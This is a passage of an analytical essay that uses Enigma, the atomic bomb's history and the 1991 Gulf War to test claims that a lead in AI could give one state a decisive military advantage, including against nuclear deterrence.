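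Laird's point about organisation is well supported, since Germany had excellent mathematicians and used them badly. His picture of two sides adapting to each other fits this case less well. The Allies adapted to Enigma, but the Germans mostly responded to imagined spies and key thefts. They could not respond to the bombe because they did not know it existed, so the contest stayed one-sided for years. A defender facing AI might similarly spend its effort on the wrong threat.

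Conditions also differed greatly from today's. Codebreaking machines were scarce, and only a few governments could build and staff them. Meyer puts the workforce of the two main Allied centres at 13,000. The British government kept the secret until 1974. In 1970 Heinz Bonatz, a former head of German naval codebreaking, was still insisting in print that nobody could have read Enigma regularly. Today private companies sell access to their most capable AI models, and by Dear's estimate to Parliament, openly released ones follow within six to twelve months. Laird recognises that wide use conflicts with secrecy but does not explore the implications. Wide use should make a long, hidden monopoly like the Allied one harder to keep, while giving many more attackers the means to attempt attacks.

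Wide access also lets defenders attack their own systems before an enemy does, as software companies do when they search their code for flaws. From 1939, Germany had people who could test its ciphers this way, but its army would not show them the messages.

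## The atomic bomb, 1933–1949

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, called atomic power moonshine. Twelve years later, two atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The American monopoly of the bomb lasted only four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. People who compare AI with the bomb draw three lessons from this history: that experts may dismiss a capability shortly before it arrives, that there may be no direct defence against it, and that whoever has it first will not have it alone for long. The evidence is stronger for some of these lessons than for others, and a reader could accept one without accepting the rest.

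### From moonshine to Trinity

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science about splitting atoms. Badash (1986) quotes him as saying that anyone who thought people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a cable printed in New Zealand two days later, left out that qualification and said that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

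The condition matters because, as Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, points out, Rutherford was discussing a new machine that fired protons at atoms. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so very few protons hit their target, and the machine used far more energy than it released.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Nazi Germany for London, read a report of the speech, and it irritated him. By his own account, he was crossing a road when he thought of using neutrons, which have no charge and can enter a nucleus easily. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would spread by itself.

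Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and later gave it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The patent did not describe a bomb. Szilard had the right principle but no element that would make it work. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog Nuclear Secrecy, much of the patent concerned a reaction between carbon and beryllium that relied on double neutrons, which nobody had observed. Each step would have produced only one particle to cause the next, so the reaction could not have grown. Szilard also suggested that beryllium might release two neutrons for each one it absorbed, but that reaction consumes energy.

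Enrico Fermi's team in Rome split uranium atoms in 1934 but thought they had made heavier elements, and Fermi won a Nobel Prize partly for this mistake. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nuclei might be breaking up, but she offered no proof and few people took notice. In December 1938, Otto Hahn in Berlin found that uranium did break into large pieces when neutrons struck it, a process now called fission. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that once the news spread, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw within about a week that a chain reaction might be possible.

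Such a reaction can grow by doubling. If every split atom causes two more to split, then after 80 doublings about 2⁸¹ atoms have split, which is 2.4 × 10²⁴ atoms, or nearly a kilogram of uranium. With fast neutrons each doubling takes roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so all 80 take less than a millionth of a second. Slow neutrons cause fission more readily, but a bomb that relied on them would blow itself apart before much of the uranium had reacted. The American programme overlooked this problem for two years, until British scientists pointed it out.

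A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, called the critical mass, or too many neutrons escape. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, in Paris, estimated the critical mass of uranium at 44 tons, or 13 tons with a shell to reflect neutrons back. No aircraft could have carried such a bomb. Early in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a bomb using fast neutrons would need only a pound or two of nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form that makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. They wrote a secret memorandum to the British government, which set up the MAUD committee to investigate. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible and would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235.

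The head of the American programme, Lyman Briggs, filed the MAUD report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and then lobbied for the project. The United States had spent $15 million by September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge, and spent about $1.8 billion over the next three years. At its peak, the project employed some 125,000 people. The United States tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 (the Trinity test) and dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima three weeks later.

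### What the experts knew

| Expert | Judgement | What was known | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutherford, 1933 | Atomic energy is moonshine with present means | Proton beams use more energy than they release | Right about the beams, but fission supplied other means |
| Szilard, 1933–34 | A neutron chain reaction could release energy on an industrial scale | No element that would sustain one | Right in principle, wrong in most details |
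| Fermi, early 1939 | A chain reaction has about a 10 per cent chance | Fission, but not how many neutrons it releases | Fermi ran the first reactor in December 1942 |
| Niels Bohr, 1939 | A bomb would require turning the whole United States into a factory | Separating uranium-235 is very laborious | The project took 0.4 per cent of American output at its peak |
| MAUD committee, 1941 | A $20 million plant could make ten bombs a year | The critical mass is small | Right that a bomb was feasible, but the American uranium plants cost over 40 times as much |

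People who were right about the physics often badly misjudged the cost. When Bohr saw the American plants, he joked that he had been right after all about the scale of the work, and he had a point.

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a book that argues advanced AI would kill everyone. It recounts that Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, which he put at 10 per cent, and that the physicist Isidor Rabi answered that 10 per cent was not remote if people might die of it. Ord describes a related misunderstanding between Fermi and Szilard over what it meant to be conservative. Fermi thought it meant assuming that nothing dramatic would happen, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real and taking precautions. Ord sees the same confusion today between AI developers, who think caution means assuming slow progress, and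 safety researchers, who think it means assuming fast progress.

Ord concludes that a prominent scientist's firm dismissal is much weaker evidence than people tend to think. This is reasonable advice, but the moonshine story supports it less well than it seems to. Rutherford's claim was conditional, and Ord mentions evidence that Rutherford privately warned the British government that nuclear energy might one day affect war. Wellerstein thinks a sensible person could have ignored Szilard's patent before anyone discovered fission. The story also reflects a *selection effect*, the error that arises when people examine only the cases they remember for a dramatic outcome. People remember Rutherford's dismissal because the bomb followed, while hardly anyone collects the dismissals that turned out to be correct.

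The physicists changed their minds quickly once they knew about fission. Much of the later American delay came from officials who had the evidence and did not act on it. Rutherford's dismissal was good only until physicists learned more. If an expert says that AI cannot do something, it helps to ask which missing piece of knowledge the claim depends on and whether anyone would recognise it if it appeared. Fermi's team, for example, produced fission more than four years before anyone understood what it was.

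Some ordinary errors had serious consequences. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and concluded that it would not work in a reactor. They never repeated the measurement properly and relied instead on heavy water from a Norwegian plant, which the Allies sabotaged. British scientists had made the same mistake, but the Americans told them about it.

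### A weapon without a direct defence

Britain's air defences in 1940 could succeed even if most bombers got through on each raid, because each bomber did limited damage. Suppose that ten aircraft carry one atomic bomb each, and the defenders have a 90 per cent chance of shooting down each aircraft, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, and one may be enough to destroy a city. With atomic bombs, Baldwin's claim that the bomber would always get through became a serious argument against relying on air defence.

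Five years before the first test, Frisch and Peierls wrote in a memorandum that no shelters would be effective on a large scale against an atomic bomb. They thought the best reply to a German bomb was to threaten Germany with another, so they advised Britain to build one even if it never meant to attack first. Such a threat may deter an attack, but it does not make the target any less vulnerable to one.

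Building deterrence took much longer than describing it. The defender needs weapons that will survive a first strike and can reach the attacker, and it has to know who attacked. The Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949 and no bombers that could reach most American cities and return until the mid-1950s. The United States and the Soviet Union later put missiles in submarines and hardened silos, which made them more difficult to destroy. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though nobody can say how much of this is due to deterrence and how much to luck.

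Some writers want to apply deterrence to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in which rival states would refrain from seeking dominance through AI because each could sabotage the other's projects. Nuclear history gives this proposal little direct support. Nuclear deterrence discourages states from using a weapon, whereas the proposal would discourage them from developing a capability, and the American monopoly on the bomb did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

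*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) covers several of these difficulties. It collects five papers, commissioned by the American research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Karl Mueller notes that sabotage and cyberattacks can be covert, which makes them hard to deter by threatening punishment. James Fearon expects mutual nuclear vulnerability to survive AGI, but worries that AGI could help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction. Such groups may be hard to identify and have no cities to lose, so the threat of retaliation that Frisch and Peierls proposed would work poorly against them.

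### What the monopoly achieved

From 1945 to 1949 the United States had the only atomic bombs. If being the only country with a capability were enough to give it a decisive advantage, the United States should have had one in those years.

The American monopoly was weaker than it sounds. According to figures the government later declassified, the country had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948. Ord reports that estimates made just after the war implied production of 16 to 18 bombs a year. Many scientists had gone home, and the plutonium reactors had technical trouble. The armed forces stored the bombs in parts, which took a trained team about two days to assemble, and in 1948 only about 30 aircraft could carry them.

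Cost was another limit. Plutonium releases about two million times as much energy per kilogram as the best earlier explosive, but Ord thinks an additional plutonium bomb probably cost more than the equivalent amount of TNT. American bombers had also killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single raid in March 1945 with conventional bombs. An AI system that does something new but costs a great deal to run could likewise be an enormous jump by one measure and hardly an improvement by another.

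In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals into the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet occupation zone. In July President Truman sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. B-29s had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic weapons. American and British crews flew food and coal into the city until Stalin lifted the blockade the following May. The American monopoly on the bomb had not prevented the blockade, which failed mainly because of the airlift. The bomb may have discouraged Soviet pilots from shooting down the transport aircraft, but Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war so soon after the last one.

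In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the bombing to kill about 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity. It did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, or the bombing to seriously reduce the Soviet army's ability to advance into western Europe.

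The monopoly was probably still useful, because it made western Europeans feel safer while the United States sent most of its wartime army home. The bomb did more against Japan, whose government surrendered six days after the attack on Nagasaki. But Japan was already losing, and Soviet troops had invaded Manchuria on the same day as that attack. Ord considers it unclear whether the invasion alone would have led Japan to surrender.

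The bomb may understate the advantage AI could give, because the United States had too few bombs to be decisive, whereas a developer can run as many copies of a model as its computers allow. But a government would still have to decide to use its lead, and American leaders chose not to attack the Soviet Union during the four years when only the United States had the bomb.

### The Soviet bomb arrives early

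Officials disagreed from the start about how long the monopoly would last. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, warned that a technically capable country could catch up in three or four years. Groves expected a rival to need perhaps 20 years. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), sent to Truman that July, gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date.

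The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, about ten months before the earliest date the CIA had thought possible and almost four years before the date it had thought most probable. The American lead, counted from the Trinity test, was four years and six weeks, about half the eight years that the CIA's most probable date implied.

The United States was much better at detecting the Soviet test than at predicting it, and its estimate had barely changed as the test approached. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), written that October, contrasts the explosion with a 1 July forecast that still put the earliest date in mid-1950. Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, reports that CIA analysts repeated the mid-1953 date three days before Truman announced the test. Burr also recounts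 that their director had told the president on 9 September that radioactivity over the North Pacific might have come from an atomic explosion in Asia. The analysts had little contact with the people doing scientific intelligence.

The CIA admitted in 1948 that it could not tell how far the Soviet project had got, so it extrapolated from American, British and Canadian experience. According to Military Online's *JOE-1* (2009), its analysts did not yet know how deeply Soviet spies had penetrated the American programme. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Ord gives the usual estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. If so, it would have tested a bomb by 1950 or 1951 without any spies, still well before 1953, so underestimating espionage explains only part of the CIA's error.

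Attempts at secrecy sometimes gave information away. Soviet physicists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when well-known physicists stopped publishing in scientific journals. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that was supposed to leave out the most sensitive details. The first version mentioned by mistake that by-products could stop a reactor from working, and the second version omitted the sentence. Soviet readers compared the two and learned that the problem was important. They had already learned the most valuable fact from Hiroshima, which was that the money and effort would produce a working weapon.

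Other countries took longer to catch up. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain needed seven years after Trinity, nearly twice as long as the Soviet Union. A lead over one determined rival can evidently be shorter than the lead over everyone else, because a country that knows how to build something still has to build it.

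Ord infers that even an AI developer with security as tight as that at Los Alamos would lose its key ideas to rivals within two months to two years, so it could not count on finishing the system first and then taking time to make it safe. This is probably the most useful lesson anyone has drawn from the bomb's history. The AI case may be worse, because someone who steals a finished model can run it on any sufficiently powerful computers, whereas the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors after it had stolen the bomb's design.

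### How far the comparison holds

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Many critics say the two technologies are too different, but she argues that the comparison can still give people a vocabulary for rivalry between states, warn them about policies that failed, and make radical proposals easier to discuss. That is a fair defence of using the comparison to design policy, but not of using it to predict what AI will do to defences, because a prediction requires the causes to be alike.

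One failed policy was the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance and rejected it. Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023) quotes Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's conclusion that such schemes can win broad support, but that it may be "tenuous and cynical".

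Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether racing is itself dangerous. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states do not know how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed makes developers cut corners. The bomb's history provides some support for both views. Germany gave up on a full bomb programme in 1942, but American scientists did not know this and kept racing. In 1943 some of them began theoretical work on radioactive poisons because they feared Germany might use them. Better information could have calmed the Americans, but Ord points out that it would probably have made the Germans speed up.

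The most important physical difference between atomic bombs and AI is that bombs require uranium or plutonium, which take large plants to produce. The RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares four technologies that people have proposed as models for governing AI.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
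| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, as of the 1970s |
| Expensive to compete | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer concludes that nuclear-style controls might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor. He treats encryption as a warning, because American export controls failed to stop the software from spreading. The same AI system could resemble nuclear technology during training and encryption software after release. Training a leading model takes large buildings full of specialised chips, which inspectors could in principle visit, but anyone can copy the model file once its developer releases it.

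Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection as Kreps and Brundage, add that civilian and military AI often look identical, so checking one requires intrusive access to the other. They propose that leading states and companies agree on ways to mark military systems as distinct from civilian ones. Controlling materials also has limits, even for nuclear weapons. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but the Soviet Union still had a bomb four years later.

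Governments ran every serious nuclear programme in the 1940s, whereas private companies lead in AI. The American government could decide what to do with its bombs without asking shareholders or customers. AI is also a *general-purpose technology*, one that spreads through many sectors and changes how each works, as electricity did. A government that restricts it therefore gives up benefits across the economy, which makes restraint harder to agree on than it was for bombs.

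Hiroshima also showed everyone what the bomb could do, and AI has had no comparable event. But Röhrlich, a historian at the University of Vienna, warns against "ahistorical juxtapositions" of the two technologies in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. She thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of the bombings persuaded world leaders to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which many people propose as a model for AI, was not founded until 1957. States did not sign the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons until 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima.

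## The Gulf War of 1991

In early 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in six weeks, wrecked much of a large army and lost a few hundred people. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb had not produced such a one-sided result. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) uses this victory to argue that an AI lead of a few years, or even a few months, could be decisive. He assumes that technology explains the result, an explanation that military analysts have disputed since the 1990s.

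### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, thought it plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He thought hundreds of millions of copies of such an AI might then make ten years of progress in AI methods in one year and produce superintelligence. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reported that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this thesis, so he had a financial stake in it.

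He credits the Coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust. He calls the difference "utterly and completely decisive", though not godlike. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in. Planners would normally want three to five attackers for each entrenched defender, but by his account the Coalition barely matched Iraq in troops, tanks and artillery. In a ground war of 100 hours, the Coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He puts the dead at 292 for the Coalition and 20,000 to 50,000 for Iraq.

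Aschenbrenner then supposes that superintelligence would compress a century of military development into less than ten years. At ten times the old pace, a lead of two or three years would matter as much as the 20- or 30-year lead he thinks the Coalition had. If progress were faster still, a lead of a few months might be enough. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress.

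Faster research would not shorten every step between an idea and an army that can use it. The US Army began developing its M1 tank in the early 1970s, received the first ones in 1980 and took them to war in 1991. Much of that time was spent building tanks and training crews. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to speed up production too, but that is a separate prediction, and the Gulf War is not evidence for it.

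### The war and the forecasts

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the Coalition began bombing in January 1991. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) gives the most useful account of what followed. The bombing quickly crippled Iraq's air defences and then continued almost unopposed for over a month. Iraq had 26 divisions of conscript infantry near the Saudi border, nine better army divisions behind them, and eight divisions of the Republican Guard, its elite force, well to the rear.

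On 24 February US Marines attacked near the coast while two army corps, which had secretly moved west, swung round the Iraqi flank. Iraqi conscripts surrendered in large numbers, but the Republican Guard fought. Over the next few days the American VII Corps destroyed as many as 1,350 tanks. It lost 47 dead and no more than 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire.

Biddle counts 240 Coalition dead among 795,000 troops, or fewer than one in 3,000. Aschenbrenner's higher figure probably includes accidents. The two also disagree about the relative size of the forces. Biddle finds that the Coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis overall, because many Iraqi units were well below strength, but not in several of the main battles.

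Forecasts of Coalition casualties were far too high. The most accurate published forecast was three times the actual number, and the next best was six times. Most were too high by more than a factor of ten, and some official forecasts were reportedly too high by a factor of more than 200. Some forecasters had used Israel's 1967 victory as their model of a very one-sided war, but the Coalition's loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's.

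### The Battle of 73 Easting

Nearly everyone had expected the Coalition to win, so Biddle, a defence analyst, set out to explain why it won with so few losses. Most writers credited either American technology or Iraqi weakness. The political scientist John Mueller, for example, wrote that the Iraqis barely fought.

Biddle finds that none of the usual explanations is enough by itself. Bombing destroyed nearly half of Iraq's tanks but less than a quarter of the Republican Guard's, and at least 600 of the surviving tanks fought back. Despite the outflanking move, the Coalition still faced hard fighting because VII Corps attacked the Guard head-on. Superior tanks cannot be the whole explanation either. The Marines mostly used M60A1 tanks from the 1960s, older than the Guard's Soviet-designed T-72s, yet they lost fewer tanks than the US Army did with its modern M1A1s. At the army's training centre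 in the Mojave Desert, a resident force with imitation T-72s almost always beats visiting units with M1A1s, although it also knows the ground better.

Iraqi incompetence alone does not explain the Coalition's light losses. Other armies that fought weak opponents had loss rates at least ten times as high, including Israel in 1967, Britain against the Italians in North Africa in 1941, and the Royal Marines against Argentine conscripts in 1982.

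Biddle's main example is the battle of 73 Easting, fought on 26 February and named after a map line. In a sandstorm, an American unit of nine M1 tanks and twelve lighter armoured vehicles met the main defences of a Guard brigade. It destroyed 37 T-72s and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. It and two neighbouring units destroyed 113 vehicles in total. Iraqi fire destroyed one American vehicle and killed one soldier.

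The American crews were very good, hitting with 85 per cent of their shots at ranges of up to 2,000 metres. The Guard made elementary mistakes. It heaped sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The heaps could not stop a modern tank shell, and on a flat plain they showed the Americans where to aim. Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main force. A one-word radio message would have been enough, or the commander could have treated an outpost's silence as a warning.

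Coalition air power made the lack of warning much more damaging. After weeks of bombing, many Iraqi crews stayed out of their tanks because aircraft were targeting the tanks. When the first American shells landed, some crews seem to have mistaken them for another air raid and run to their shelters.

### Refighting the battle on a computer

After the war, researchers reconstructed the battle minute by minute from documents, surveys of the ground and interviews with the Americans who had fought there. The US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that advises the Pentagon, then refought it on a computer with some of the conditions changed. Biddle reports these results:

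| American side | Iraqi side | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in 1991 | As in 1991: tanks not dug in, no warning | 2 |
| As in 1991 | Tanks dug in, no warning | 5 |
| As in 1991 | Tanks not dug in, warning received | About 2 |
| As in 1991 | Tanks dug in, warning received | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | As in 1991 | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Tanks not dug in, warning received | 39 |
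| No thermal sights, no control of the air | As in 1991 | 40 |
| Strung-out formation | As in 1991 | More than 25 |

Thermal sights detect heat, so American gunners could see through the sandstorm while the Iraqis could not. But the sights work only on exposed targets, and a properly dug-in tank stays below ground until its own crew sees an enemy. The shooting then starts at short range, and the Americans lose most of their advantage. In a simulation that corrected both Iraqi errors, the Americans lost over 70 per cent of their vehicles.

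The table also shows that the effect of skill depended on technology. With thermal sights, the Americans lost about two vehicles whether or not the Iraqis had a warning. Without the sights, a warning raised American losses by 23 vehicles, from 16 to 39.

Biddle concludes that mistakes are more damaging against advanced weapons than they were against older ones, provided the attacker is skilled enough to exploit them. New technology therefore widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but does less to change a war between two skilled ones. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because a decisive advantage has to work whatever the other side does, and the Coalition's low losses depended on Iraqi mistakes.

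Aschenbrenner could reply that the Coalition would still have won if its losses had been heavy. Biddle explains why losses were low, but he gives no reason to think Iraq could have kept Kuwait. The reply is fair, but expected losses affect whether a government attacks at all. Many more members of Congress might have opposed the war if they had expected the Coalition to lose most of its vehicles in each battle.

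The simulations are also limited to one battle in open desert and two Iraqi errors. The simulated Iraqis otherwise fought as well as Americans, so the worst result for the Americans came against a kind of brigade that Iraq did not have, one with Iraqi equipment but American skill.

### Biddle's critics

Two other defence analysts, Mahnken and Watts (1997), argued in *What the Gulf War Can (and Cannot) Tell Us* that Biddle had based a theory of war on a single brief engagement and left out air power. They thought bombing had already beaten the Iraqi army and that the units that survived to fight were irrelevant. They instead explained the result by "situation awareness", meaning how well each side understood what was happening around it, and by friction, the Prussian theorist Clausewitz's term for everything that makes simple things difficult in war.

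Biddle answered his critics at length in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997). He wrote that the simulations took up about eight of his 40 pages, and that he had treated air power as one of the technologies that mattered. Roughly five Iraqi divisions had moved into VII Corps's path after the ground war began, although his critics called the Iraqis "blinded" and "pinned down". He also argued that bombing could not have caused the Iraqis' incompetence, because they had fought just as badly throughout the 1980s against Iran, which had posed no serious threat from the air.

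Biddle has the stronger argument, at least about the Guard. But his critics had a point about awareness, since crews who shelter from an imaginary air raid have plainly lost track of the battle. Biddle said he was sympathetic to the idea, and thought skilled people get such awareness from good equipment. He objected that Mahnken and Watts had not said what evidence could prove their version wrong.

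Daryl Press, a political scientist, argued that either better technology or better skill would have been enough. He pointed to a battle at Wadi al-Batin, where he said Iraqi shells could not penetrate the M1A1's armour even at close range. Biddle replied that at least 76 T-72s scored between four and eleven hits in total in that battle. They still knocked out four M1A1s by hitting the thinner side and rear armour, which a skilled defender would have aimed for.

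### A revolution in military affairs?

The argument mattered because many American officers and analysts believed the Gulf War had begun a "revolution in military affairs", in which precise long-range weapons and control of information would replace the great tank battle. Mahnken (1995), in *War in the Information Age*, expected armies to win by paralysis and shock instead of wearing each other down. His co-author Watts (1996), in *Doctrine, Technology, and War*, was more cautious and thought history set some limits on how much the conduct of war would change in the coming decades.

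Biddle feared that the Pentagon would pay for new weapons by cutting training. That would weaken the skill that had made its existing weapons so effective, while the new ones would help mainly against opponents it could already beat. He later developed his theory in the book *Military Power*, which the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation* contrasts with the Pentagon's technology-led plans of the early 2000s. Both sides could cite the wars of that decade as evidence. American forces took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003 with a much smaller army than in 1991, then spent years fighting insurgents who had few advanced weapons.

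Even the 1991 victory looked less decisive later. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Less than Splendid Little War* reported that after ten years the triumphant official account had become obsolete. The Coalition had freed Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein still ruled Iraq. In *How Much Can Technology Change Warfare?*, the historian Michael Howard had warned American officers in particular against searching history for lessons, arguing that it can at best raise questions and provide warnings. Lessons from the Gulf War are especially prone to selection bias. A fair sample of wars with a large technological gap would include Vietnam and Afghanistan, which the United States lost despite its technological lead.

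### If AI supplies the skill

In 1991 military skill came from people and took years of training. Buying T-72s did not give Iraq crews and officers who could use them well. AI might change this, because a system that plans an attack, keeps vehicles in formation and aims their guns would supply equipment and skill together.

Biddle's theory then supports Aschenbrenner's conclusion. If advanced weapons magnify differences in skill, and AI gives one side both better weapons and better skill, that side could win as lopsidedly as the Coalition did in 1991, even against armies that are competent by today's standards. AI could also prevent some of the attacker's mistakes, such as the strung-out formation that raised American losses from two vehicles to more than 25 in the simulation.

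Defenders could use AI as well. Even an older model might detect that an outpost had gone silent and alert crews to return to their tanks. If openly released models catch up with the leading ones as quickly as Dear estimated, many armies could have such help. In the simulations, a defender with inferior equipment did very well once it corrected both of its errors. But correcting just one barely helped, so a model that prevented most mistakes but missed a serious one might make little difference.

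Skill also requires more than good advice. The Republican Guard could have learned from any Western army manual to dig in its tanks, but someone still had to make tired soldiers dig. AI that advises officers would do little to solve this problem, while AI that operates machines directly would avoid it.

In his reply to Press, Biddle thought it likely that Iraq would have done about as badly with American equipment and the same skill, so the Coalition did not need a technological lead. But he conceded that "gross inferiority" would be disabling, and that an army with the weapons of 1991 could not expect to repeat the Coalition's victory against the Iraqi army of 2091. This concession matters even more for AI, because if AI compressed a century of military progress into a few years, the slower side's skill might hardly matter. The Gulf War cannot show what happens when the gap is that wide.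 The Spanish conquests involved a wider gap than the Gulf War, but epidemics and native allies also helped the Spaniards.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but a country that overwhelmed Russia or China on the battlefield could still lose its own cities to nuclear strikes. Aschenbrenner therefore also argues that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would probably let one state destroy another's nuclear forces before they could be used. He expects that better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, and that millions or billions of drones the size of mice would cross the border undetected and sabotage the weapons. Robot factories would make thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile, and AI might invent methods nobody has imagined yet.

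*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also argues that a large lead could have this effect. The paper notes that military planners have long considered a disarming first strike, which could start and end a great-power war within hours.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt it. They argued this in Foreign Affairs in 2025 and in more detail in an interview published in March 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organisation. They start from the *second strike*, a country's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. An attacker could try to remove that ability by destroying all the country's weapons at once, cutting the links between its leaders and their forces, or shooting down the missiles it fires in return.

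Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of sea, and seawater blocks radar. Sound travels farther, but modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellites and underwater drones. But watching even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. Still, from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realised, partly because the Soviet navy was slow to make its submarines quieter.

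AI seems better suited to finding the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives software plenty of pictures to learn from. AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search and bomb. But a country can use cheap countermeasures, such as hanging netting over roads, building dummy trucks, driving faster and moving under cloud. It doesn't need AI as good as the attacker's to do this, much as Israel coped with Egypt's Sagger missiles without an equivalent.

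As an example of missile defence, Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies stopped about 99 per cent of what he calls 300 missiles, though about half were slow drones. Long-range nuclear missiles travel at 20 times the speed of sound and leave a defender less than 30 minutes to respond. Winter-Levy mentions an American plan that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. Decoy warheads also cost much less than the interceptors needed to hit them.

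The two authors are least sure about cyberattacks on command networks. AI might find weaknesses in them, but an attacker could not test its software on the real networks without appearing to start a war. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarine captains carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the country, and the Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

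The attacker's uncertainty is probably the best objection. Suppose an attacker must destroy 100 submarines, launchers and silos and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, it destroys all of them only 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a single surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. The failures might also be correlated, since a decoy that fools the software once may fool it everywhere. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that claimed to know where every Chinese weapon was. The president could not rehearse the attack, and would be risking American cities if the system was wrong.

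Some strategists would accept less than perfect success. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage from a nuclear war, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If a government believed AI could destroy nine-tenths of an enemy's weapons, it might threaten war more readily. Winter-Levy says most academic specialists reject this reasoning because the remaining tenth would still be devastating.

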